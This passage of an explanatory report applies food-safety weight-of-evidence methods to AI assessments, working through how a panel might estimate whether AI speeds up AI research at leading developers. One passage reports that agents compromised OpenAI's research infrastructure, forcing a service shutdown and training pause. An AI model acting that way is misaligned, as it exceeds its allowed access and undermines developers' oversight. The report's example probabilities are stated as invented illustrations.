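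The probabilities in the Delphi study don't apply to the UN panel's claim, because the two concern different events. An agent that nobody can shut down would meet the UN panel's definition of loss of control even if it harmed no one, while the Delphi experts estimated the probability of catastrophic harm, including harm from people who deliberately misuse AI. Adding the study's figures together would not give the probability that at least one catastrophe occurs, which Saeri and colleagues did not estimate, because the categories can overlap. For example, a terrorist who used AI to make a bioweapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

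### The comparison

The table applies the five questions to the UN panel's announcement on loss of control, the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities, and a developer's report that contains exactly the items on STREAM's checklist.

| Question | UN panel's announcement | Delphi study | Report that meets STREAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the question exact? | **Partial.** Defines loss of control but sets no period | **Partial.** Sets a period of five years, but many kinds of harm count as catastrophic | **Partial.** Explains the capability and threat that each test is relevant to |
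| Are the search and exclusions stated? | **Absent.** Mentions "wider research" but not how the panel chose it | **Absent.** Explains how the team recruited experts, not what evidence they used | **Absent.** No item covers tests that the developer ran but left out |
| Is the evidence grouped and weighed by a rule? | **Partial.** Names three conditions and separates the incident from future risks, without weights | **Partial.** Experts gave reasons, but no rule connects them to the figures | **Partial.** States which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability |
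| Does the conclusion have probabilities? | **Absent.** A bare statement that there is "no assurance" of control | **Present.** 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | **Partial.** Gives uncertainty for the scores, but the conclusion about risk can be in words |
| Is disagreement visible? | **Absent.** Presents findings as the panel's own | **Present.** Reports sharp divergence on catastrophic outcomes and publishes the data | **Present.** Describes "notable disagreements" about the results |

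The UN panel's brief doesn't describe a search method, but this is a minor omission because a press release has no room for a list of excluded papers. The lack of a probability matters more, because EFSA wants the overall probability in the executive summary, where busy officials will see it.

None of the three columns is marked "present" for the search or the weighing. A reader of any of these documents would struggle to accept some steps and reject others, as BfR and EMA did with EFSA's assessment of bisphenol A.

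### When lighter documentation is justified

People who write AI assessments have good reasons to document less than EFSA does. EFSA's own rules already allow for some of these.

The UN panel published its brief within months of the incident, and developers often work to meet a launch date. EFSA allows quicker methods and shorter reports in an emergency, but its 2017 guidance (Hardy et al.) makes no exception to the three basic requirements. A panel short of time could still meet them for one claim in a single page.

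The emergency rule suits the UN panel's brief better than a developer's report. EFSA reserves it for exceptional limits on time and resources, and a company that releases several models a year can foresee its deadlines. Such a company would benefit more from EFSA's rule that assessors who follow a standardised procedure can cite it and explain why it applies, without describing every step again. A developer could publish its procedure once, then write a short report for each new model covering the results and any departures from the procedure.

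Thorough tests are expensive, so regulators face the related problem of how much testing they can fairly require. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for the EU in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. They suggest starting with cheap tests and continuing to costly ones only if the results are inconclusive or worrying. For example, the HonestCyberEval test shows a model the section of code that contains a security flaw. Real attackers get no such help, so a model that fails despite it is unlikely to be dangerous in this way, but a pass is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

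Suppose 95% of models that could carry out a real attack would pass the test, and so would 60% of those that couldn't. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, in favour of the model being dangerous. A failure has a ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or one eighth, so it is far more informative. A developer whose model clearly fails can reasonably end the assessment there.

This argument supports running fewer tests, but it doesn't justify recording less. Skipping an expensive test may save weeks, and a sentence explaining the decision takes a minute to write. Mougan and colleagues also say that regulators should consider how far a company's constraints are "self-inflicted", a description that could fit a launch date the company chose.

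EFSA's provisions for emergencies and open questions don't solve the problem of confidential data. For example, publishing the details of a test of an AI model's biological weapons capabilities could help someone build a weapon. Under STREAM, developers can leave such details out of the public report if they give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. Readers have to trust the third party, but they learn that the evidence exists and that an outsider has examined it. The developer can usually still publish its conclusion, the weight it gave the confidential evidence and any disagreement, since these need not reveal how to make a weapon.

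Hardy and colleagues say that a request to review the state of science on a topic calls for weight-of-evidence assessment, just as a single question does, because the conclusions generally come from weighing and integrating evidence. EFSA's procedure would therefore apply to the UN panel's preliminary report and the International AI Safety Report, which both review a whole field. Saeri and colleagues describe the International AI Safety Report as cataloguing threats from algorithmic bias to catastrophic loss of control.

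A panel with a broad mandate can't do this for every sentence. It could choose the ten or so conclusions that governments are most likely to act on, turn each into an exact question, and complete EFSA's one-page summary table for it. Verbal ratings are enough for intermediate questions, so the panel would need probabilities only for those conclusions. The UN panel could try this soon, since it plans a fuller report for 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

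## An AI panel's question and evidence file

A panel like the UN's could start by assessing whether AI systems are speeding up AI research, a claim that governments may soon act on. If they are, new models will arrive sooner and officials will have less time to prepare for them. No standard procedure exists for judging this claim, so the panel would have to do a case-specific assessment.

### From a vague question to an exact one

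"Is AI accelerating AI research?" would fail EFSA's test because it has several correct answers. "Accelerating" can mean that research is faster with AI than without it, or that research keeps getting faster. If research had been 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it in every quarter since 2025, the answer would be yes in the first sense and no in the second. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines a third sense, "self-sustaining acceleration", in which better AI makes progress speed up even if staff and computing power stay the same. "AI research" is also vague, since it could mean university papers or work on OpenAI's next model.

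The panel could ask this instead:

> By what factor did AI systems raise the rate of AI research progress at a leading developer in the third quarter of 2026, compared with the same staff and computing power without them?

Four terms still need definitions, and the panel could choose these:

- "Research progress" is growth in algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues define this efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If a developer needs a third as much as a year ago, its efficiency has tripled.
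- "AI systems" are language models and the agents built on them, including coding assistants.
- "A leading developer" means the average of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the factor were 1.3 at one and 1.8 at the other, the original wording would have two correct answers.
- "Without them" means that nobody at the developer uses these systems from 1 July to 30 September, and the computing power that ran them goes to experiments.

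The last definition matters because agents use a growing share of that computing power. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported when it launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

The factor compares two growth rates. Suppose efficiency rises by 32% in the quarter with AI, a rate that would triple it in a year, and would have risen by 20% without AI. Because growth compounds, the panel divides the logarithms, so the factor is ln 1.32 ÷ ln 1.20, or about 1.5.

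An ideal study of this question would compare two identical copies of each developer, one of which loses its AI systems for the quarter. The choice of quarter poses a problem for this comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 20 July the company shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. A copy of OpenAI without agents would have had neither the incident nor the pause.

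If the panel counts the pause as an effect of AI, its answer could be lower. Suppose AI makes research 1.6 times as fast, but all research stops for 2 of the quarter's 13 weeks. The factor falls to 1.6 × 11 ÷ 13, or about 1.35. OpenAI didn't stop all its research, so the pause would reduce the factor by less than this. The panel could reasonably assume the same pause in both copies, because governments want to know how much AI helps when developers can use it. It should make this choice before it looks at the results, and test the other choice later.

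The possible answers are

- below 1.1, which includes a slowdown;
- 1.1 to 1.5;
- 1.5 to 2;
- above 2.

A factor exactly on a boundary belongs to the higher range. At a factor of 2, a developer would make a year's progress in six months.

### Three smaller questions

Most of the available evidence concerns only part of this question, so the panel splits it:

1. How much more work do staff get done with AI?
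2. Which parts of research does AI speed up, and which still depend on people?
3. How much faster is progress when staff get more done but computing power stays the same?

The second question matters because a process is limited by its slow steps. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, now that its AI system Claude writes so much of the code. The company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law: when one step speeds up, the next slowest becomes the limit.

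Suppose coding takes 40% of research time and AI makes it four times as fast. Total time falls from 100 units to 60 + 10 = 70, so research is 1.43 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would be only 100 ÷ 60, or 1.67, times as fast. A panel that reads "four times as fast" in a company's report therefore can't choose "above 2" on the basis of that figure.

### What developers measure

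OpenAI published its figures on 6 September 2026. Some run only to mid-August, so those cover part of the quarter. OpenAI counted every eight hours of agent running time as one agent-workday. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than staff worked. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

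These figures measure how much OpenAI uses agents, so an agent that runs all night and fails still adds to the total. The number of experiments per active experimenter tracks research output more closely, and in August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its available computing power had also grown significantly, and the panel's question holds computing power constant.

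Other OpenAI figures help with the second question. An AI classifier judged whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of activity, and it warns that "researcher" in its figures includes managers and people who build infrastructure.

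We can't calculate a speed-up from Anthropic's best-known figure, that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code. Suppose staff used to write 100 lines a day. Claude's share is 80% if they now write 20 lines and Claude writes 80, which leaves the total unchanged. It is also 80% if they still write 100 and Claude adds 400, which makes the total five times as large.

Favaro and Clark (2026), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, report that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This measures a change in the total, but the panel wants to compare research with and without AI in the same quarter. Between the two dates, things other than the AI systems may also have changed. More lines may also mean longer code for the same job.

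### Programmers with and without AI

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has run randomised trials that compare the same kind of work with and without AI. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI.

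The follow-up began in August 2025 with 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. Others refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent ran, so they found it hard to report how long a task took.

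*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a whole company, a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set the goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it adds the change to the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

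Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of that rise could have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change in output over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level raised output by a factor of 1.46.

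That estimate depends on the statistical method. The same approach gives about 1.22 when averaged over all the months in which developers used AI. Two other methods, which compare users only with people who had not yet started, give 1.14 and 1.18, and neither is significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

To compare the trials with the company study, the panel has to convert METR's changes in task time into changes in speed. A task that takes 18% less time is done 1.22 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.82).

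| Study | Published result | Speed or output factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's first trial | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| METR's follow-up, returning developers | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| METR's follow-up, new developers | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |
| He and colleagues, raw change | 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month | 2.09 |
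| He and colleagues, main estimate | 0.38 on a logarithmic scale | 1.46 |

The company study also bears on the second question because it examined how the extra code was reviewed. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, though He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects.

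### What workers estimate

Several pieces of evidence rely on people's estimates of their own gains. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median answer for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the measure, and the median for speed was 3 times. The survey had 349 participants, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

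Looking back to March 2025, survey respondents estimated a factor of 1.3, though the developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI at that time. Both results could be right, because the two groups differ and the value of work isn't the same as speed. But METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. METR suspects its staff were thinking of earlier research that found a gap between how much people think AI helps and how much it does.

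The summary site gentic.news reports a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, whose median estimate was that they produced about 4 times their usual output with the model Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 4 from the model's system card. The two figures probably come from the same poll, so the panel should count them as one piece of evidence unless the original documents show otherwise.

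METR (2026) also examined records of coding-agent sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026, and estimated that they did tasks about 1.5 to 13 times as fast with the agent. It treats this as a soft upper bound on the agent's benefit, because someone who finishes some tasks ten times as fast probably doesn't produce ten times as much value overall.

### Tests on research tasks

Developers also test their models on research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues summarise recent results from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but they solved few complex debugging problems.

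In another test, Anthropic compared a model's choice of the next step in a research session with the researcher's choice. Gentic.news reports that the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. To use this result, the panel needs to know who judged which choice was better and how Anthropic picked the sessions. If it picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, even a mediocre model would often choose better.

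These tests indicate which tasks AI might take over, but they don't measure how much time researchers save once they have explained the task, waited for the result and checked it.

### A model of the feedback loop

The third question, how extra work turns into progress, needs a model. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities to find out whether better AI leads to enough research to sustain an acceleration by itself:

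- The return to research is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows compared with research effort. They set it at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- The second quantity is how much research effort increases when AI capabilities rise by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
- The third is how much capabilities rise with algorithmic efficiency, for which they use 6.5.

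The acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, so the second quantity has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at around 9%, which gives a product of about 0.6. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself but could soon, because the effect seems to be growing.

This result doesn't answer the panel's question, because AI could double the speed of research even if the feedback were too weak to sustain itself. The 9% also comes from engineers' reported gains, so the model can't be an independent check on those reports.

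The panel can still use parts of the model. In a simple version, the rate of progress is proportional to research effort raised to a power, λ. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because people duplicate one another's work, doubling the effort multiplies the rate by only 1.41. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research, which is λ divided by a second number that describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The return is 1 if both numbers are 1 and also if both are 0.5, so the panel can't work out λ from their estimate alone.

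Doubling staff output also doesn't double research effort, because effort includes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went on researchers' salaries. They assume that an input's share of spending equals its influence on effort. On that assumption, and if the share stays fixed, doubling staff output multiplies effort by 2 to the power of one third, or 1.26. It could therefore multiply progress by only 1.26 even if λ is 1.

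### Grouping the evidence into lines

The panel can now arrange this evidence in five lines. A full search would add more pieces to most of them.

| Line of evidence | Main pieces | Question it helps answer | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Developers' activity records | OpenAI on agent use and experiments; Anthropic on code | 1 | Complementary |
| 2. Trials and field studies | METR's two trials; He and colleagues | 1 | Standalone for question 1, complementary for the main question |
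| 3. Estimates of personal gains | METR's survey and session records; Anthropic's poll | 1 | Standalone for question 1, complementary for the main question |
| 4. Performance on research tasks | Developers' tests; OpenAI's success and intervention rates | 2 | Complementary |
| 5. Economic model | Cunningham and colleagues | 3 | Complementary |

None of these lines answers the main question by itself. The factors in lines 2 and 3 look like answers, but they describe individual people's work. If the panel rejected line 5, it would need another way to infer progress from work. If a developer published an estimate of the overall factor, the panel would list it as a separate line and mark it as standalone.

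The panel also needs to record where the lines of evidence overlap. OpenAI supplied figures for lines 1 and 4, and both use its definition of a researcher. Line 5 uses estimates from line 3. METR ran both trials in line 2 and produced much of line 3.

### Data gaps

The most serious gap is that nobody outside the AI developers regularly measures how much AI speeds up the developers' own research. Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show this and that the evidence has to come from within AI companies. But a company that measures itself can choose what to publish and when to change a definition. OpenAI plans to change its approach as its methods improve. That is sensible, but readers can compare one quarter with the next only if OpenAI also keeps publishing the old measure.

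An independent body could fix this by using the same definition every quarter and publishing every result, interesting or not. It would need the developers to give it access to their staff and records.

The panel should list four other gaps:

- None of the trials took place at a leading AI developer. The participants were programmers elsewhere, and research also includes choosing ideas and interpreting results.
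- The current rate of progress is uncertain. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from a 1.5-fold rise in efficiency each year for small models to a tenfold rise, though they don't all cover the same parts of training. Without the figure for small models, the lowest estimate is a 2.5-fold rise. As growth rates, 2.5-fold and tenfold still differ by ln 10 ÷ ln 2.5, or about 2.5, which is larger than most of the effects the panel is trying to detect.
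- Nobody has published how developers divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents.
- Evidence on how far extra staff can make up for limited computing power is inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to reduce the last gap. Developers could ask research managers how much more progress they would make if they doubled only their researchers, only their computing power, or both. If managers said that doubling only the researchers would raise progress by 30%, an AI system that doubled every researcher's output might have a similar effect.

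The panel may have no power to demand missing data, but it can ask OpenAI and Anthropic for specific figures and publish the requests along with any replies.

### What the panel leaves out

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed METR's follow-up trial and found that AI made tasks 6% faster overall, and 12% faster where developers had expected a large benefit. METR also summarised the trial in a progress report. The panel should keep both the reanalysis and the progress report on file, but should not count them as additional evidence because they cover the same developers as the trial.

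| Left out | Reason | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TFD's reanalysis | Uses the same data as METR's follow-up trial | Small speed-up |
| Earlier experiments that He and colleagues cite | Tested isolated tasks, not continuing work | Speed-ups of 21–56% |
| Public benchmarks | Measure what AI can do, not how fast research goes | Rapid improvement |
| Forecasts in METR's survey | Concern March 2027 | A factor of 2.5 |
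| News reports and summary sites | Repeat figures from other documents | Mixed |

Most of these items point towards a larger speed-up, so leaving them out may lower the panel's answer. The panel should report this and check it in the uncertainty analysis.

METR's first trial used tools from early 2025, which are out of date by the third quarter of 2026. It is still safer for the panel to keep the trial and account for the older tools when judging its relevance, because dropping it would remove the only result in the file that found a clear slowdown. If the panel prefers a cut-off date, it has to apply the same date to every study, including those that found large gains.

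The ban on second-hand sources also applies to the file. The Next Web and gentic.news are useful leads, but the panel should replace them with Anthropic's own documents before it weighs the figures. It should also obtain the study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers that He and colleagues cite, and probably add it to line 2. That study found roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when engineers used AI most.

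### The documents the panel must hold

Before it starts weighing the evidence, the panel should have five documents.

1. The protocol contains the exact question, the definitions, the four possible answers, the selection criteria and the planned methods. It needs a date, and a list of results that members already knew when they wrote it. Most people who are qualified to sit on this panel will have seen the headline figures, so the panel can't claim that it chose its criteria without knowing the results.
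2. The search log gives the date, place and search terms of each search, who ran it and how many items it found. The panel also saves a copy of every web page and notes the version of every preprint, since both can change.
3. The exclusion list covers every item the panel considered potentially relevant but left out, with the reason and the direction of the result.
4. The table of lines names the pieces in each line, marks the line as standalone or complementary, and records overlaps and data gaps.
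5. The declarations state who produced and paid for each piece, and what interest they have in the result.

For this file, the declarations would begin like this:

| Evidence | Producer | Interests and support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Research acceleration* | OpenAI | It measured its own staff and sells the agents they use |
| Code figures and staff poll | Anthropic | It measured its own staff and sells Claude |
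| Company field study | Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and one independent researcher | The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis or writing; the first author has since joined Microsoft |
| Trials, survey and session records | METR | It paid the follow-up trial's participants, and its own staff took part in the survey and supplied the session records |
| Economic model | Cunningham and colleagues | METR gave financial and administrative support and employs the lead author |

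METR has a role in three of the five lines, which the panel could easily miss if it checked only author names. Members should declare their own ties to developers and research organisations on the same sheet. Where a producer doesn't disclose who paid for the work, the panel writes "not disclosed", because readers could take an empty cell to mean there was nothing to declare.

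## How the AI panel would weigh and integrate its evidence

The panel first replaces the news reports in its file with the June 2026 document they summarise, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The panel had left open how Anthropic chose the research sessions in which Claude picked a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time. *When AI builds itself* explains that staff deliberately chose 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged whose step was better. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' step was judged better only about 20% of the time.

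If one moment in ten were a detour, Claude would choose better in about 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% = 24% of all moments. Nobody has published the real proportion of detours. The test is useful for comparing one model with the next, but the panel can't treat 64% as the share of research decisions that Claude makes better than people.

### Rating reliability and relevance

The panel rates each piece of evidence for reliability and relevance, and gives a reason for each rating. Reliability is high if correcting the known faults would hardly change the reported figure, and low if it could change the figure by half or more. Relevance is high if the figure, assuming it is correct, would need little adjustment before the panel could use it, and low if the panel could only guess at the adjustment.

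| Line | Evidence | Reliability | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | OpenAI's agent-workdays and experiment counts | Moderate: company logs that no outsider has checked | Low: they count activity, and computing power grew too |
| 1 | Anthropic's code figures | Moderate: gaps in the records of who wrote what | Low: they count lines, not progress |
| 2 | METR's first trial | Moderate: randomised, but with a wide margin of error | Low: early-2025 tools, and programmers outside AI laboratories |
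| 2 | METR's follow-up trial | Low: developers held back tasks that AI would have sped up | Low: late-2025 tools, and programmers outside AI laboratories |
| 2 | He and colleagues' company study | Moderate: the result depends on the statistical method | Moderate: recent tools, but an ordinary software firm |
| 3 | METR's survey | Low: people guessed their own gains | Moderate: technical workers, mostly not at the two developers |
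| 3 | Anthropic's staff poll | Low: people guessed their own gains | High: the right people and the right comparison |
| 4 | Developers' success rates on real tasks | Low: AI systems graded AI systems | Moderate: real research work, but no measure of time saved |
| 4 | Anthropic's code-speed test | High: a computer timed and checked the results | Low: the gain depends on how slow the code was at the start |
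| 5 | Cunningham and colleagues' model | Low: very uncertain inputs | High: it connects staff output to progress |

Anthropic's speed test and its staff poll show why the panel needs two columns. In the test, Claude rewrites the code that trains a small AI model to make the code run faster. Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading this as a speed-up of real training. Much real code has far less room for improvement. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a program running at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

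In the poll, staff compared their output with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. This comparison is very close to the panel's first sub-question, but the answers are guesses, and Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower than the median of 4. A combined score would rank the test and the poll equally, even though the panel can use the poll's figure with caution and can't use the test's at all.

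Much of the file consists of companies' reports about themselves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that researchers at leading laboratories have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution. These incentives don't make a number wrong, but the panel should check for choices that could have made it larger. For example, Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer, but the opening of its document compares current output with 2021–2025, while the main text compares it with 2024. Output had already begun to rise in 2025, so the two comparisons shouldn't give exactly the same factor, and the panel would ask which baseline is correct. Anthropic also calls eightfold "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and the panel should record that remark next to the figure.

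Ratings by a developer's own model need a different check. According to a Claude judge, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the model it grades, it will overlook them. People could re-rate a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they accepted 85% of the sessions the judge had passed and 10% of those it had failed, the corrected success rate would be 0.76 × 0.85 + 0.24 × 0.10, or 67%.

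Evidence about AI tools loses relevance faster than evidence in most fields. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. On that trend, it would have grown 16-fold between the middle of METR's first trial and the middle of the third quarter of 2026. The trial may have measured early-2025 tools correctly, but it gives the panel little information about current ones.

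### A model of how faster tasks become faster progress

The panel's conceptual model has two stages. AI speeds up some tasks, which raises what staff produce overall, and higher staff output then raises the rate of progress. For the first stage the panel can use a standard formula for speeding up part of a job, which expresses Amdahl's law:

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of working time that the affected tasks would take without AI, s is how many times as fast they become, and S is the speed-up of the whole job. Two cases show how it behaves:

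- If p = 0.5 and s = 5, then S = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1) = 1.67.
- If p = 0.26 and s = 10, then S = 1 ÷ (0.74 + 0.026) = 1.31.

AI speeds up the affected tasks twice as much in the second case, yet the overall gain is smaller because it affects about half as much of the work. Once s is large, raising it further achieves little. In the first case, doubling s to 10 would increase S only to 1.82, while raising p from 0.5 to 0.75 would increase it to 2.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the share of research tasks that AI can do and its efficiency at those tasks. The panel should also keep p and s separate, because most of the large numbers in its file describe s.

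The formula assumes that staff do one task after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies it to computer hardware design, cautions that real work doesn't follow such a simple sequence. If a reviewer is free only on Thursday, it makes no difference whether AI finishes the code on Monday or Wednesday. To find such delays, the panel would need records of when each task started and finished, and which tasks had to wait for others.

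### Why the share of work that AI "leads" is not p

Suppose a developer reports that its AI leads 26% of its research work. That does not mean p is 0.26, because p is the share of time the work would take without AI, and the developer measured a workplace that already uses it.

If the AI-led work takes 26 of every 100 working hours today and would take ten times as long without AI, the same output would need 260 + 74 = 334 hours without AI. Then p is 260 ÷ 334, or 78%, and S is 3.34 instead of 1.31. The same reported share can therefore give very different values of S, depending on how the developer counted.

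Staff also give AI work that nobody would otherwise have done, which adds to the share that AI leads but doesn't belong in p. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors at Anthropic. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years, but nobody would have spent four years on it, so this isn't time saved. Conversely, p should include work that people lead and AI speeds up, such as an experiment that a researcher designs and an agent programs.

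### From staff output to progress

For the second stage, the panel can estimate how much progress speeds up by raising S to a power, w. If w is 1, progress speeds up by the same factor as staff output. If researchers have to wait for scarce computing power, w is lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a salary share of costs of about a third, which suggests a w of one third if duplicated effort doesn't reduce the gain. A 1.67-fold rise in staff output would then speed up progress by a factor of 1.67^(1/3), or about 1.19.

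The panel also must not infer the factor from the trend in progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that developers may need more automation just to maintain the current pace. If ideas are becoming harder to find, progress could stay level with AI and slow down without it. The panel is comparing those two situations, so the factor could be 1.5 even if progress has not sped up.

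### Lines that share a source

The dependencies between the lines of evidence also belong in the conceptual model. *When AI builds itself* supplies evidence for three lines: code figures for line 1, the staff poll for line 3 and several tests for line 4. Claude judged both the success of the sessions and the choice of next steps, so if it was too generous, it would have inflated both results. The panel's file already records METR's role in lines 2, 3 and 5, and that line 5 uses self-reported gains.

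The panel should therefore repeat the analysis leaving out each producer in turn, as well as each line of evidence. It can keep line 5's salary share when it removes line 3, because that figure doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of their own productivity.

### The gap between task gains and finished output

METR estimated that its staff did tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with an agent. In the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised the number of finished code changes per developer by a factor of 1.46 on their main estimate, and as little as 1.14 with other methods. Under Hardy and colleagues' rule on inconsistency, the panel can't discard either result just because it conflicts with the other.

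The panel first considers the faults it has already recorded in the evidence. METR's figures come from sessions in which people chose to use an agent, and they probably chose tasks that suited it. This selection accounts for some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

The conceptual model offers an explanation that the panel can test. Rearranging the formula gives p = (1 − 1/S) ÷ (1 − 1/s). For a fourfold gain on tasks and a 1.46-fold gain overall, p is 0.315 ÷ 0.75, or 42%. The two results are compatible if the affected tasks used to take about 42% of developers' time. The company's records from before it adopted AI might show whether they did. If the tasks had taken 80%, the formula would predict a 2.5-fold gain overall, and the panel would have to look for another explanation, such as a queue for code review.

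This explanation doesn't work for Anthropic's poll, because staff estimated their total output, not the speed of particular tasks. For total output to quadruple, AI would have to affect at least 75% of the work, even if it cut the time for those tasks to zero. Research staff at Anthropic may use AI that much more than programmers at an ordinary firm. They may also have overestimated their gains, or thought mainly of the tasks where AI helped most.

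The correct answer could also differ between programmers at software firms and researchers at leading developers. The panel asked only about the researchers, so it can give the company study less weight for relevance. But it has no measured result from a leading developer to use instead, so it keeps both 1.46 and 4 as possible answers and reports the disagreement in its conclusion.

### An invented conclusion and its weak points

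Jackson and colleagues reviewed a method for converting test scores into risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out that method in six steps. The panel can't use the whole method because its question doesn't end in a harm, but the last two steps suit it well. In those steps, experts estimate AI's effect on each part of the model, and a computer simulation combines the parts.

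Each member would give a most likely value and a range for p, s and w. A computer would draw thousands of combinations from these ranges and count how many fall within each of the four answers. Because AI capabilities tend to improve together, it should often pair a high p with a high s. Drawing them independently would produce too few very high and very low results.

This simplified example uses a few fixed values. Its probabilities are invented to show the method and are not estimates of AI's effect. The members consider four values for staff output: 1 (no gain), the two results from the formula, and the poll's figure of 4. They also consider three values for w. Each cell in the table gives the factor for progress that results from one pair of values.

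| Staff output (probability) | w = 1/3 (40%) | w = 2/3 (40%) | w = 1 (20%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (10%) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.31 (30%) | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.31 |
| 1.67 (40%) | 1.19 | 1.41 | 1.67 |
| 4 (20%) | 1.59 | 2.52 | 4.00 |

To get the probability of a cell, the panel multiplies the probabilities of its row and column, which assumes they are independent. The cell with 1.41, for instance, has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The panel then adds up the probabilities of the cells within each range to reach its conclusion.

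The panel then removes line 3, the estimates of personal gains. Without it, the members have much less reason to believe in a fourfold gain, so they change the probabilities for staff output to 15%, 40%, 40% and 5%. For the last two columns of the next table, the panel restores line 3 and instead fixes w at its lowest or highest value.

| Factor for progress | All evidence | Without line 3 | w always 1/3 | w always 1 |
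| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1.1 | 22% | 31% | 40% | 10% |
| 1.1 to 1.5 | 50% | 56% | 40% | 30% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 16% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 or more | 12% | 3% | 0% | 20% |

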